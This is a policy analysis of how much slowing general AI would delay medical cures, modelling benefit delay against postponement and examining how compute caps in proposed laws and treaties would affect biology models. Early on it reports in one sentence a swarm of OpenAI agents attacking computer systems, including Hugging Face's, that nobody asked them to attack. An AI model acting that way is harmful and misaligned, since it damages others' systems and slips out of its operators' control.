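# How much would slowing general AI delay its benefits? Comparing narrower research routes

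## The claim that slowing AI costs lives

People who want to slow AI development usually cite safety. They argue that AI systems are gaining abilities faster than anyone is learning to control them, and that a slower pace would let safety work catch up. The most common objection is that advanced AI might cure diseases that now kill millions of people a year, and if so, each year of delay would prolong those deaths by another year. The strength of this objection depends partly on how soon other research would find the same cures.

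General AI means a system that can do most cognitive work at or above human level. Such a system could read everything published on a tumour, choose the experiments, interpret the results and draft the application for a clinical trial. It could also do a tax lawyer's job. Superintelligence means general AI that is far better than the best humans at nearly everything.

A narrower route is any research programme that aims at a particular outcome and does not depend on general AI. It may use specialised AI or no AI at all, as in the decades of laboratory and field work on malaria vaccines. Tool AI is AI that people keep under control by withholding at least one of high autonomy, high generality and superhuman capability. AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind program, predicts a protein's shape from its amino acid sequence far better than any human can, but it is Tool AI because it can do very little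 else.

In this report, the postponement, Δ, is the number of years by which a policy delays general AI. The benefit delay, D, is the number of years by which the policy delays a given outcome, such as a treatment for Alzheimer's disease. Anyone who says that each year of postponement leads to another year of preventable deaths is assuming that D equals Δ.

### Kinds of policy and the postponement each implies

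Slowing AI development is the mildest of the proposed policies. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Dario Amodei, who runs the leading AI company Anthropic, asked his own industry to slow down. He gave two reasons. AI systems had begun to do much of the work of building their successors, a process called recursive self-improvement. And a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, including those of the AI company Hugging Face.

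Training and research continue under pacing, as Amodei uses the word. Companies take the time to make each model safe, and outside evaluators confirm that they have done so. His plan has three steps: evaluators who work inside the companies with roughly the same access as employees, common limits among companies in democratic countries, and an attempt at agreement with authoritarian governments. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) reported that the second step would need the US government to waive antitrust law so that competitors could talk. For the third, Amodei suggested a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. He compared it with the SALT treaties on nuclear missiles and judged it barely possible.

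Amodei wrote that even "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, provided that researchers spent it on alignment, which means making an AI system's goals match what its developers intend. So his Δ, if the plan worked, would be one or two years. He thought a slowdown made little sense in 2023, because researchers could not learn much about the dangers from the weak models of that time. He thinks they can learn a lot from today's models.

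His second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published at the end of November, outlined legislation for risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on self-improvement and a general principle of pacing. The speed limit would now make a company wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable new model to improve later ones, and a government agency could extend the wait. Anthropic promised to try a 14-day version itself. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reported that the company had also delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks.

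The length of the wait such a rule imposes is a poor guide to Δ. Eli Lifland, in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), ran the proposals through a model of AI progress built by the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group he writes for. He assumed, generously, that the 60-to-90-day wait began in January 2027 and covered every incremental improvement. In the model, AI able to do all AI research arrived about two months later, and AI able to do nearly all white-collar work, which is closer to general AI, arrived 3.5 to 5 months later. The second delay is presumably longer because more generations of AI models go through the wait before that point.

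A 14-day wait, if Anthropic kept it up throughout, moved the same two dates by about two weeks and four weeks. The six-week training delay moved the arrival of dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because the company's research continues during the delay. Lifland thinks that figure is slightly too low. These estimates are medians with large uncertainty. If they are roughly right, the proposed waiting period would by itself gain less than six months of the years that Amodei hoped for.

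A pause stops some part of the work outright, though which part and for how long vary a good deal. 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (2026) recounts how OpenAI halted its largest training run for a few weeks in 2026 to tighten security and run more tests. In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (2026), the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving describes a larger pause. A company stops all its frontier training runs, and perhaps its small-scale capabilities research too, and moves the staff to alignment and product work. It resumes training if its pause does not lead others to pause. Under such a plan, Δ might be a few months or many years, and nobody could know which at the start.

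Lifland wants to pause AI research and development as soon as possible and then try hard to negotiate an international slowdown. He would resume only if the Chinese government seemed determined to race regardless, and then as slowly as the United States could manage without losing. He thinks making the risk very small takes "many years" of slowdown, because he does not believe anyone is a year or two away from knowing how to align a superintelligent system. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so he thinks the two countries probably need an agreement. Amodei also writes that the right choices could make the risks very small, and Lifland reads him as expecting to achieve this mostly through a domestic slowdown. They therefore want to reduce the risk to about the same level, but disagree about the necessary Δ by a factor of several.

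A pause might also outlast the order that began it. The pseudonymous forum writer wolajacy (2026), in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump we'll ever have*, argues that AI progress now depends on the momentum of investment. Once investors are scared off, only the slow improvement of computer chips would drive progress, so a pause "probably equals an AI winter", a long slump in funding and results. Katja Grace, in *Live disagreements with people around me* (2026), finds this sort of worry baffling. She says that if the technology is as good as its admirers expect, people won't forget about it. Neither prediction has been tested, because the world has not yet tried an industry-wide pause.

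A cap on training compute limits how much calculation a developer may use to train a model. Lifland favours a similar measure, a cap on the computing power that companies use for AI research and development, and prefers it to Amodei's idea of blocking models past certain capability thresholds until their safety has improved to match. None of these measures has a fixed duration. Under a cap, researchers would keep finding better algorithms, so progress would continue more slowly, and Δ would grow for as long as the cap held anyone back. Under a threshold, Δ would be the time the safety work takes.

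The longest proposed delays are bans with no end date. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have a bill that would permanently outlaw superintelligent AI, according to Common Dreams. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, propose a treaty of unlimited duration. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), reads them as wanting superintelligence eventually, after a very long delay. A ban that never ended would make Δ infinite, and the entire benefit would be lost. A ban on superintelligence might also hold back general AI, depending on where legislators draw the line between them.

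### The argument in steps

Whichever of these policies a government chose, the objection to it would run as follows.

1. General AI would bring cures for major diseases soon after its arrival.
2. The policy postpones general AI by Δ years.
3. No other research would bring those cures sooner than the postponed general AI.
4. So the cures arrive Δ years later than they would have done.
5. In each year without the cures, L people die whom the cures would have saved.
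6. So the policy costs about Δ × L lives.

The usual argument for the opening premise is that research labour is scarce. If a computer system could do everything a medical scientist does, its owners could run many copies, and there would be a team for each problem that nobody now has time to work on.

Bostrom gives the largest value for L. He estimates that disease, ageing and other causes kill 170,000 people a day, or about 62 million a year. He expects superintelligence to cure all diseases and reverse ageing, so L includes almost all of these deaths, and a two-year delay would result in about 124 million additional deaths. For someone who expected cures only for, say, cancer and heart disease, the same calculation would give a smaller number.

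His paper is also the fullest statement of the objection. Bostrom responds to the title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book by writing that one could equally say "if nobody builds it, everyone dies". He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease deciding whether to have a dangerous operation. Waiting may bring a better surgeon, but the patient can die in the meantime. He also models the tradeoff between the chance of an AI catastrophe and deaths from ordinary causes. In that model, even a high chance of catastrophe is often worth accepting.

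Bostrom has reservations about some of the premises. He allows that a medical breakthrough could come from AI that isn't general, or from medicine without AI, and that this would justify waiting much longer for general AI. He thinks such a breakthrough is more plausible if general AI is still several decades away. He also doubts that systems just short of general AI would lower death rates quickly, because new treatments must go through long clinical trials and then take more time to reach most of the world.

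The same idea appears in less formal sources, and wolajacy repeats the line about everyone dying almost word for word. A September 2026 podcast, ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk: Pacing the Frontier*, discussed how much an eighteen-month pause would set back cancer cures. In *A Cheeky Pint with Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2025), John Collison asked Amodei whether the big risk was really that slower progress would leave people worse off than they might have been. Amodei answered that members of his family had died of diseases that medicine cured a few years later, so he understood the stakes.

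Amodei accepts much of the objection but still wants a slowdown. In the first pacing essay, he writes that AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years. He mentions his father, who died of a disease that became curable soon afterwards, and his own early-stage cancer, which doctors could not have treated fifty years ago. In the second essay, which begins with his training as a biologist, he says he moved into AI in 2014 because he had come to think it would eventually be the most effective way to speed up medical research. He calls a stop or a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons include the benefits, the danger that authoritarian states would get there first, and his belief that companies can build AI safely. He sees the lost cures as a reason to keep Δ short, but not to keep it at zero.

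In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz complains that Amodei asserts AI's great potential without arguing for it. This is a fair criticism of the passages above, which are mostly autobiography and offer little to persuade a reader who doubts that general AI would cure any particular disease.

### The replies, and what evidence can test

One reply is that narrower tools would be enough to bring the cures in time. The physicist Anthony Aguirre therefore proposes developing Tool AI instead of general AI. 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation, argues that a halt to more powerful models would still leave the existing ones in use, and that people have barely begun to apply those to science and medicine.

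The other reply, from the physician Emilia Javorsky and others, is that intelligence is not the main constraint on medicine, so general AI would bring cures much more slowly than its advocates expect.

Some of the premises are much easier to test than others. The claim that no other research would deliver the cures sooner is the easiest, because specialised AI and ordinary laboratory work both have a record of results, and there are past cases in which scientists lost one line of research and had to take up another. The claim that general AI would bring cures soon after its arrival is a forecast, so researchers can test only parts of it. They can measure how much of the time between an idea and a treatment is spent on thinking and how much on trials, and they can check whether more general AI systems have so far outperformed specialised ones at the same scientific task.

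Models such as Lifland's are almost the only basis for estimating Δ, and no one can compare their output with events until a government has had a policy in force for some time. L is easier to estimate because countries record deaths and their causes. But mortality tables don't show which diseases general AI would cure, or how soon people dying of each disease would receive a cure once it existed.

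## Why a delay to general AI is not the same as a delay to its benefits

Suppose general AI would produce a treatment for Alzheimer's disease ten years from now, and a policy postpones general AI by five years. If a university laboratory finds an equally good treatment in year 8 without general AI, the policy does not delay treatment for patients. If the laboratory succeeds in year 12, patients wait two years longer. They wait the full five years, with a full year of extra deaths for each year of postponement, only if the laboratory needs until year 15 or later.

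Let G be the date at which the general route would deliver the treatment if there were no policy, and N the date at which the narrower route would. Patients benefit from whichever comes first, so they get the treatment at the smaller of the two dates, min(N, G). The policy moves the general route's date to G + Δ. It may also move the narrower route's date, and N′ stands for the new one. The benefit delay is then

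$$D = \min(N', G+\Delta) - \min(N, G)$$

If the policy doesn't affect the narrower route, N′ equals N, and D lies between 0 and Δ, because delaying one of two routes never makes the first arrival earlier and the general route still delivers the benefits by G + Δ. Multiplying Bostrom's daily death toll over a two-year delay gives 124 million deaths. Given his other assumptions, this figure is therefore an upper limit unless the policy also slows narrower research.

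### The average delay when the dates are uncertain

Nobody knows N in advance, so the useful quantity is the expected delay: the average of D over all the dates at which the narrower route might deliver, weighted by their probabilities. Take G as known for now, and suppose that the policy doesn't affect N. Consider any one day between G and G + Δ. Without the policy, patients would already have the treatment. With it, they have the treatment only if the narrower route has delivered by then. D is the number of days in this period on which they are still waiting, so the expected delay is the sum, over all those days, of the probability that the narrower route has not yet delivered. In continuous time the sum becomes an integral:

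$$\mathbb{E}[D] = \int_{G}^{G+\Delta} P(N > t)\,dt$$

The expected delay to a benefit is the length of the postponement multiplied by the average chance that the narrower route hasn't yet produced the benefit during that time. If that chance falls from about 70% to about 60% over a five-year postponement, the expected delay is a little over three years.

To get numbers, one has to assume something about how likely the narrower route is to succeed at different times. The simplest assumption is an exponential distribution, in which an unfinished project has the same chance of success every year, however long it has been running. If m is the median, the date by which the route has an even chance of having delivered, then P(N > t) = 2^(−t/m), and the integral comes to

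$$\mathbb{E}[D] = \frac{m}{\ln 2}\left(2^{-G/m} - 2^{-(G+\Delta)/m}\right)$$

When the policy also changes the narrower route, the expected delay is the average arrival date with the policy minus the average arrival date without it:

$$\mathbb{E}[D] = \int_{0}^{G+\Delta} P(N' > t)\,dt - \int_{0}^{G} P(N > t)\,dt$$

In the table, G = 10 years and Δ = 5 years. The figures are illustrative results of these formulas and do not describe any particular disease.

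| Narrower route's median without the policy | Narrower route's median with the policy | Expected delay to the treatment |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 10 years | 2.1 years |
| 20 years | 20 years | 3.2 years |
| 40 years | 40 years | 4.0 years |
| 20 years | 15 years | 2.4 years |
| 20 years | about 8 years | 0 |
| 20 years | 60 years | 5.3 years |

In the first three rows, the policy does not affect the narrower route. Even a fairly slow route brings the average delay below five years, though one with a 40-year median shortens it by only one year. Outcomes vary widely around these averages. With a 20-year median, patients have about a 29% chance of no delay, a 59% chance of the full five-year delay and an 11% chance of something in between.

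Each further year of postponing general AI adds slightly less to the treatment's expected delay than the year before, because the narrower route has had longer to succeed. With the 20-year median, the first year adds 0.7 years and the fifth adds 0.6. Even a permanent ban on general AI would delay the treatment by about 20 years on average. It would prevent the benefit only if no narrower route could ever deliver it.

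The expected delay also depends on when general AI would deliver the treatment. With the same 20-year median and five-year postponement, the expected delay rises to 4.3 years if general AI would deliver the treatment in two years, because the narrower route has had almost no time to produce it first. If general AI would deliver it in 20 years, the expected delay falls to 2.3 years. People who think general AI is close therefore have more reason to worry about both lost cures and safety.

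The exponential assumption favors narrower research in one respect, because it allows a treatment to arrive next year, which is impossible for a laboratory that hasn't begun clinical trials. If the narrower route still had a median of 20 years but was certain to deliver between years 17 and 23, the expected delay would be the full five years, not 3.2. We therefore can't estimate how much a policy would delay a treatment from the median alone, since two routes with the same median can have very different chances of early success.

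In the last three rows, the policy changes the narrower route. If governments and companies redirect money and staff to it, and its median falls from 20 years to 15, the expected delay falls from 3.2 years to 2.4. To bring the expected delay to zero, the median would have to fall to about eight years. It would have to fall that far because without the policy both routes are running, and the average wait for the first to finish is only 8.5 years. With the policy, the general route can't help until year 15, so the narrower route has to match that average almost alone. How quickly scientists change direction in practice is a separate empirical question.

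A badly drafted policy could instead slow the narrower route. A cap on computing power might hold back specialised models of proteins along with general AI, or investors might stop funding anything labelled AI. If the narrower route's median rose to 60 years, the expected delay to the benefits would be 5.3 years, longer than the postponement of general AI.

### Valuing a discovery by how much sooner it comes

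Researchers who study charitable giving use the same reasoning to estimate how much a donation achieves by speeding up research. In *Estimating the cost-effectiveness of research*, Owen Cotton-Barratt (2014) asked how much money society should put into medicine or nuclear fusion. Cotton-Barratt argues that if one group doesn't solve a problem, somebody else will usually solve it later, so a donation should get credit only for the benefits that come before the problem would have been solved anyway.

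His model multiplies three quantities for each future year: the probability that the solution comes in that year, the value of having it a year sooner, and the fraction of a year by which an extra dollar brings it forward. If the field is spending $1 billion a year when the solution comes, an extra dollar brings it forward by a billionth of a year. Adding up the results for all years gives the expected value of the extra dollar. For fusion, he assumed annual spending of $5 billion, an annual benefit of $1 trillion, and a 50% chance of success by the time the world had spent a hundred times as much as it had so far. This gave about $22 of benefit for each dollar spent. He expected his simplifications to put the estimate off by perhaps a factor of two or three.

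Giving What We Can's *How valuable is medical research?* (2014) applied his approach to medicine. A cure helps people indefinitely, so a donor who assumes the research would otherwise never happen will credit the donation with endless benefits. If the research would have happened anyway, the credit shrinks over time. With research funding growing by 3% a year, the benefits of one year's research added up to about 33 times the benefit in a single year. The estimated cost was roughly $8,500 per additional year of healthy life, with a range of $2,000 to $36,000. The inputs were mostly rough guesses, but the method doesn't depend on them.

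The biologist Peter Medawar made a similar judgement about the structure of DNA. If James Watson and Francis Crick had not found it, he wrote, someone else would have, "almost certainly Linus Pauling, and almost certainly very soon." On this view, delaying Watson and Crick by five years would have delayed the discovery by much less. But Pauling was already working on the problem. If only general AI could find a treatment, no one else could shorten the delay by finding it first.

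A commenter on *Distinguishing the impact and value of an idea*, a Progress Forum post, objects to this way of assigning credit, arguing that an idea's total impact usually matters more than the difference its discoverer made. That may well be right for someone deciding which research groups to learn from. But a discovery's total impact is a poor measure of a policy that changes when general AI arrives, because it includes benefits that patients would receive with or without the policy.

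In his model, Cotton-Barratt assumes that other funders don't respond to a donation, though he notes that they might give more or less. Assuming that N′ equals N is the same simplification. He also counts the resources that an earlier discovery frees for other work, which the formula for D leaves out. If general AI cured Alzheimer's disease in year 10, the people searching for a cure by other means could move on to Parkinson's disease. Under the policy they keep working on Alzheimer's, so some of the harm falls on patients with other illnesses. Similarly, money that speeds up one narrower route may come from another. Adding up delays disease by disease, as if each had its own supply of scientists, would therefore understate the total.

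### Several routes at once

There is usually more than one narrower route. If several groups try different approaches, N is the date of the first success, and the question is how much each additional approach brings that date forward. Economists began studying this question for the US Air Force in the 1950s. *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts* (Nelson, 1959) found the case for parallel projects clearest when the Air Force wanted a large technical advance, didn't know which approach was best, and could build prototypes cheaply compared with the whole system.

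Scherer (2011), in *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited*, goes through a numerical example that Nelson published. The Air Force wants a new fighter. Each prototype costs 10 million dollars and takes 20 months. The design has a 0.4 probability of being good, in which case finishing the aircraft takes another 20 months and 50 million dollars. Otherwise it takes another 50 months and 100 million. With a single prototype, the whole project takes 58 months and costs 90 million dollars on average. Building two prototypes side by side cuts the average time to 50.8 months, because the chance that neither design is good is only 0.36. It also cuts the average cost to 88 million, since the Air Force is more likely to avoid the more expensive development. A third prototype would save about another four months but raise the average cost to nearly 91 million.

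Nelson put a price on each month of delay. Scherer objects that this overlooks the purpose of a research project, which is to start a stream of benefits. Finishing late loses the benefits the project would have provided in the meantime. The larger the stream, the more approaches are worth funding at the same time. The lives-lost argument uses the same method to value delay, counting the deaths in each year without a cure.

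The atomic bomb project is Scherer's best-known case. The US authorities at first backed five ways of producing the material for a bomb, and the apparent ranking of the five changed several times between 1940 and 1943. Separation by centrifuge was one of the two favourites in December 1941, but it proved unworkable at the time, and the authorities cancelled its plant in November 1942. Poorer countries later preferred it. An observer in 1941 who estimated N from the most promising approach alone could easily have chosen the wrong one.

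Dasgupta and Maskin (1987), in *The Simple Economics of Research Portfolios*, start from the fact that society gains mostly from the best result. If two teams make the same discovery, the second adds almost nothing. In their model, society's payoff from two projects is the larger of the two results, where a result can be read as the quality of an invention or how fast it arrives. If it is read as speed, the larger result is the earlier arrival, which is the min in the formula for D. So it need not be wasteful for several teams to work on the same problem, even though most of them will lose.

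### Routes that fail for the same reason

The value of a second route depends heavily on whether it can succeed when the first fails. In the example with G = 10, Δ = 5 and a median of 20 years for a single narrower route, the expected delay was 3.2 years. Two independent routes of this kind have the same combined chances as one route with a 10-year median, so the expected delay falls to 2.1 years. Four independent routes reduce it to 0.9 years. But if all four rest on the same biological idea and succeed or fail together, the expected delay is still 3.2 years. Similarly, in Nelson's fighter example, two prototypes with the same hidden flaw would take 58 months on average, as one does, and would cost an extra 10 million dollars.

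Dasgupta and Maskin criticised earlier economists, including Dasgupta himself, for assuming that research projects were either independent or perfectly correlated. They argue that competition makes projects too similar. When a team moves away from its rival's approach, the rival becomes more likely to succeed in the cases where the team fails. This benefits society but not the team, so the team has too little reason to try something different. But Bhattacharya and Mookherjee (1986), in *Portfolio Choice in Research and Development*, found in their model that neither firms nor society had any preference for correlation in itself. Dasgupta and Maskin also allow that correlation can be negative. Basic research sometimes has only one right approach, and nobody knows which, so one team's failure makes the others more likely to succeed.

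Alzheimer's research is an example of positive correlation among projects. For thirty years, its guiding idea has been that a buildup of the protein fragment amyloid beta in the brain causes the disease. Drugs that remove amyloid slow patients' decline only minimally, according to *Next‐generation Alzheimer's therapeutics*. Yet clinical trials still concentrate on well-understood biology, and their targets overlap little with those that genetic and molecular data link most strongly to risk, according to Cary, Wiley and colleagues (2026) in *Beyond the streetlight*. A count of Alzheimer's drugs in development would therefore exaggerate the chance that one works. The neuroscientist Kenneth Kosik, who helped simulate a large fund that would back many such projects at once, says in UC Santa Barbara's *A Cure for Alzheimer’s Requires a Parallel Team Effort* that more basic research is needed to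 "decrease the correlation among projects".

Correlation between the narrower routes and general AI has the opposite effect. Suppose there is an even chance that the narrower route has a 10-year median and an even chance that it never works, and that general AI has an even chance of delivering the treatment at all. If these chances are independent, postponing general AI by five years delays the treatment by 1.8 years on average. If both routes fail for the same reason, perhaps because the patient's lost brain cells can't be replaced, the average delay is only 1.1 years, because general AI would not have helped in the cases where the narrower route fails. If general AI works exactly when the narrower route fails, the average is 2.5 years. The lives-lost argument is therefore strongest when general AI could treat a disease that human scientists are stuck on.

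### Trials, and general AI that never comes

Every new drug has to go through clinical trials, whoever or whatever discovered it. If trials take eight years for every candidate, each date in the formula is eight years later, and the eight years cancel in the subtraction. A fixed lag common to all routes therefore makes every patient wait longer but doesn't change D.

A queue for trials is different because the delay depends on how fast the queue grows. Suppose a country can test one candidate a year, in order of arrival. Without the policy, general AI would deliver its candidate in year 10, behind eight others, so its trial would start in year 18. With the policy, the candidate arrives in year 15. If no others have joined the queue in those five years, three are still ahead of it and its trial still starts in year 18, so the policy causes no delay. If one new candidate has joined each year,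 the trial starts in year 23, five years late. If two have joined each year, it starts in year 28, ten years late. Any estimate for a field with scarce trial places therefore needs to include the queue's growth rate.

General AI might also never arrive, or might arrive and fail to find the treatment. In either case, postponing it would not delay the treatment. If the combined chance of these outcomes is 30%, and the narrower route keeps its 20-year median, the expected delay falls from 3.2 years to 2.3.

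This holds only if the policy does not slow narrower research. Suppose it raises the median time for narrower research to deliver cures from 20 years to 60, and general AI never delivers them. Narrower research is then patients' only route to cures, and the average delay is about 58 years if the restriction stays in force. Even a 10% chance of general AI never delivering would double the overall expected delay, from 5.3 years to 10.6. People who doubt that general AI will cure diseases therefore have especially strong reason to keep restrictions on it from affecting narrower research.

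### When the narrower route delivers only part of the benefit

So far the two routes have delivered the same treatment. Often they wouldn't. A specialised program might help chemists find a drug that slows Alzheimer's disease, while general AI might find a way to reverse it. The part of the benefit that the narrower route can't provide has to wait for general AI, and the policy delays it by the full Δ. If c is the coverage, the share of the general route's benefit that the narrower route would also deliver, the average delay weighted by benefit is

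$$c\,\mathbb{E}[D] + (1-c)\,\Delta$$

With coverage of 60%, the average delay in the main example rises from 3.2 years to 3.9. Speeding up the narrower route cannot remove the second term. Even if that route were certain to deliver its 60% before general AI, the average delay would still be two years.

Coverage can also change how long a delay people would accept. Bostrom's main model keeps the ordinary death rate constant until superintelligence arrives, so no narrower route can save anyone first. Later in the paper, he considers a case where medicine is on course to cut age-related decline by 90% within five years. Waiting 50 years for superintelligence would then carry about the same risk of death as waiting less than 10 years does now. He points out that people can plan to wait longer as soon as they see such a breakthrough coming. But when he models an immediate fall in the death rate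 to the level he expects from superintelligence, the best length of pause grows only moderately. One reason is that most of the safety gains in his model come early in the pause. The other is that his main version discounts future years of life by 3% a year, so people remain impatient for the better lives superintelligence would bring even when they are no longer likely to die waiting.

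## What makes a narrower programme a real alternative

The formula for the benefit delay assumes that a narrower route exists. People have proposed many candidates, but some would do little for patients if general AI came late. To shorten the delay, a programme has to aim at an outcome that can be compared with what general AI would bring, make progress without general AI, and be allowed to continue under the policy. A malaria vaccine programme that uses no AI would continue much as before under almost any AI policy, but programmes built on AI are harder to judge.

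### Agreeing on the outcome

Nobody can put a date on "curing cancer", because the phrase covers hundreds of diseases. Doctors already cure most men with testicular cancer, while most people with pancreatic cancer die within a year or two of diagnosis. Two people who disagree about when AI will cure cancer may have different results in mind. To compare two research routes, they need to agree on an endpoint, a measure of success chosen in advance. One example is five-year survival for pancreatic cancer, the share of patients still alive five years after diagnosis. G can then be the date when the general route would raise that share to 50%, and N the date when the narrower route would.

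Five-year survival can be a misleading endpoint. If a new blood test found pancreatic tumours a year earlier, more patients would be alive five years after diagnosis, even if nobody lived longer. The death rate from pancreatic cancer in the whole population doesn't have this problem, but it takes longer to show an improvement.

A shared endpoint also makes coverage measurable. Suppose 10% of patients now survive for five years, a narrower programme would raise this to 50%, and general AI would raise it to 90%. The narrower programme would deliver 40 of the 80 percentage points that general AI would add, so its coverage is one half. In the main example, where the policy postpones general AI by five years, coverage of one half raises the average delay from 3.2 years to 4.1.

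The same programme looks much worse when compared with the general rejuvenation that Bostrom expects from superintelligence. If a drug gives patients five more healthy years and rejuvenation would give them fifty, the drug's coverage is 10%. The average delay is then 4.8 years, almost the full postponement. Cancer causes about one death in six, but a cure for cancer alone would provide much less than a sixth of the extra years that rejuvenation would, because someone cured of cancer at 80 will probably die of heart disease, dementia or something else within 15 years.

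So coverage depends heavily on what one expects general AI to achieve. Ordinary pharmaceutical research has high coverage if the expected benefit is better drugs, only sooner, but not if it is an end to ageing, however good the drugs are. It seems best to treat better drugs and rejuvenation as separate outcomes, each with its own G and its own chance that general AI would deliver it at all.

### Whether the programme needs general AI

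We can test a programme's independence by asking how much later it would deliver results if AI companies stopped improving their general models tomorrow but everyone could keep using the existing ones.

Slowing general AI would probably not have delayed AlphaFold much. It learned to predict protein shapes from structures that laboratory scientists had worked out over decades, and it doesn't rely on a language model. Evo, a model trained on the DNA of bacteria and other simple organisms, would also keep working. *Semantic design of functional de novo genes from a genomic language model* describes how researchers prompt Evo with a stretch of DNA, which it then continues. Genes with related functions tend to lie close together in these organisms, so a well-chosen prompt can lead Evo to generate a new gene with the function the researchers want.

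Evo's successor, Evo 2, does use a training method from general AI research. *Genomic language models could transform medicine but not yet* points out that Evo 2 learns to predict the next nucleotide, or letter of DNA, in the same way that language models learn to predict the next word. If work on general models stopped, biologists would still have that method, but they would no longer get new ones from that work.

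A language model combined with an automatic checker is a harder case. The model generates many candidate proofs or programs, and ordinary software tests each one and discards the failures. With enough attempts, even a mediocre model can find something valuable. If general models stopped improving, engineers could still write better checkers and run more attempts, so progress would slow but not end. This only works where a computer can test each answer with little computation, which is possible for a proof but not for a drug's safety in people.

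An "AI co-scientist" is a frontier language model set up to read papers, propose hypotheses and rank them for scientists to test. Its quality depends largely on the underlying model. A co-scientist built on an existing model would still be available if general AI development halted, and it might be useful for years. But a much better co-scientist built on a next-generation model would depend on the same work that leads to general AI, so it is not a real alternative.

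The formula for D shows how much this matters. If the policy postpones the co-scientist's results by the same Δ as general AI, then N′ = N + Δ, and

$$D = \min(N+\Delta,\,G+\Delta)-\min(N,\,G)=\Delta$$

Patients wait the full five years, as they would without the narrower route. If the policy delays the co-scientist by half as long, 2.5 years, the expected delay in the main example rises from 3.2 years to 4.2.

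### Whether the policy would allow it

Many proposals regulate AI by its training compute, the total amount of arithmetic used to train a model. Training compute is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps such as multiplying two numbers. A limit's effect on biology research depends on where legislators set it, and the limits in two detailed proposals differ by a factor of a thousand.

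In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) proposes a cap of 10²⁷ FLOP on training and 10²⁰ FLOP per second on running a model. No developer had reached the training cap when he wrote. American companies would have to register training runs above 10²⁵ FLOP. Below the cap, the rules would depend on how autonomous, general and intelligent a system was. Developers could train a system that was strong in only one of these without permission, though they might need approval to release it. A system strong in two would need registration before training and an independent safety audit before release. A system strong in all three would need government approval before training.

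The stricter proposal is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that has long warned about superintelligence. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would have the United States and China lead a halt lasting "potentially decades". It would ban new training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would need neither. The limit is deliberately low because nobody knows how much training makes a model dangerous.

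For some biology models, the training compute has to come from rough arithmetic. *Foundation models in plant molecular biology* gives Evo 2 up to 40 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, and more than 9.3 trillion nucleotides of training data. A common rule of thumb multiplies the parameters by the units of data and then by six:

$$6 \times (4\times10^{10}) \times (9.3\times10^{12}) \approx 2.2\times10^{24}\ \text{FLOP}$$

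EvolutionaryScale says it trained its protein model ESM3 with just over 10²⁴ FLOP. An older protein model, xTrimoPGLM-100B, used about 6 × 10²³ FLOP. According to Epoch AI's *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives*, that was six times the level at which a US executive order, since rescinded, required developers to report biology models. Aguirre estimates that AlphaFold used a hundred-thousandth of the compute of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. GPT-4 was below his cap of 10²⁷ FLOP, so AlphaFold must be below 10²².

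The table shows how each proposal's compute limits would treat a new model of the same size, without any special exemption.

| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Draft treaty | Aguirre's proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold | below 10²² | No approval needed | Below the registration level |
| xTrimoPGLM-100B | about 6 × 10²³ | Needs approval and monitoring | Below the registration level |
| ESM3 | just over 10²⁴ | Banned | Below the registration level |
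| Evo 2 | about 2.2 × 10²⁴ | Banned | Below the registration level |

Evo 2's training compute was about twice the treaty's limit and less than a four-hundredth of Aguirre's. The treaty would mainly restrict successors to ESM3 and Evo 2. Scientists could keep using these two models because they already exist. They could also train them further for particular tasks with up to 10²³ FLOP, though anything above 10²² would need approval.

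The technical body that would run the treaty could also exempt larger training runs for medical technology, self-driving vehicles and other uses that its director considers safe. A separate article permits and encourages research on particular applications, including drug discovery, medical diagnosis and materials science. Scher and colleagues clearly want this work to continue, though they acknowledge that their plan gives up some beneficial capabilities.

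I would expect the exemptions to be harder to use than they sound.

Either the United States or China could veto them. Any run above 10²² FLOP would also need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, who could see the training code and data. If the extra steps raised the narrower route's median from 20 years to 25, the expected delay in the main example would rise from 3.2 years to 3.8.

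Classifying biology models could also be a problem. The treaty restricts research into better ways of training general-purpose AI, and Epoch AI puts ESM3 and Evo 2 in its "general-purpose" category together with frontier language models. Evo 2 can do many different jobs in biology but can't write a contract or plan a business, so a sensible regulator would probably treat it as a specialised system. However, its training method is similar to a language model's, so an improvement to one might help the other. Above 10²² FLOP, the treaty would also limit developers to techniques on an approved list. Evo 2's designers would have needed approval before using its new architecture, StripedHyena2, which can process sequences of up to a million bases.

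Aguirre's rules restrict biologists much less, but they are also unclear in places. He classes AlphaFold as strong in intelligence but not in generality, while he counts MuZero, a DeepMind program that learned several board and video games, as strong in both. By that standard, Evo 2 might also count as general, in which case it would need registration and an audit. He also suggests stricter treatment for an expert virology system, even a narrow and passive one, because of what people could do with it.

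Companies often make a small, specialised model by distillation, which means training it on the outputs of a larger one. Aguirre would add the larger model's training compute to the smaller one's total, which would prevent companies from using distillation to get around the cap. A chemistry model distilled from a system above the cap would also be above it, however small the model was.

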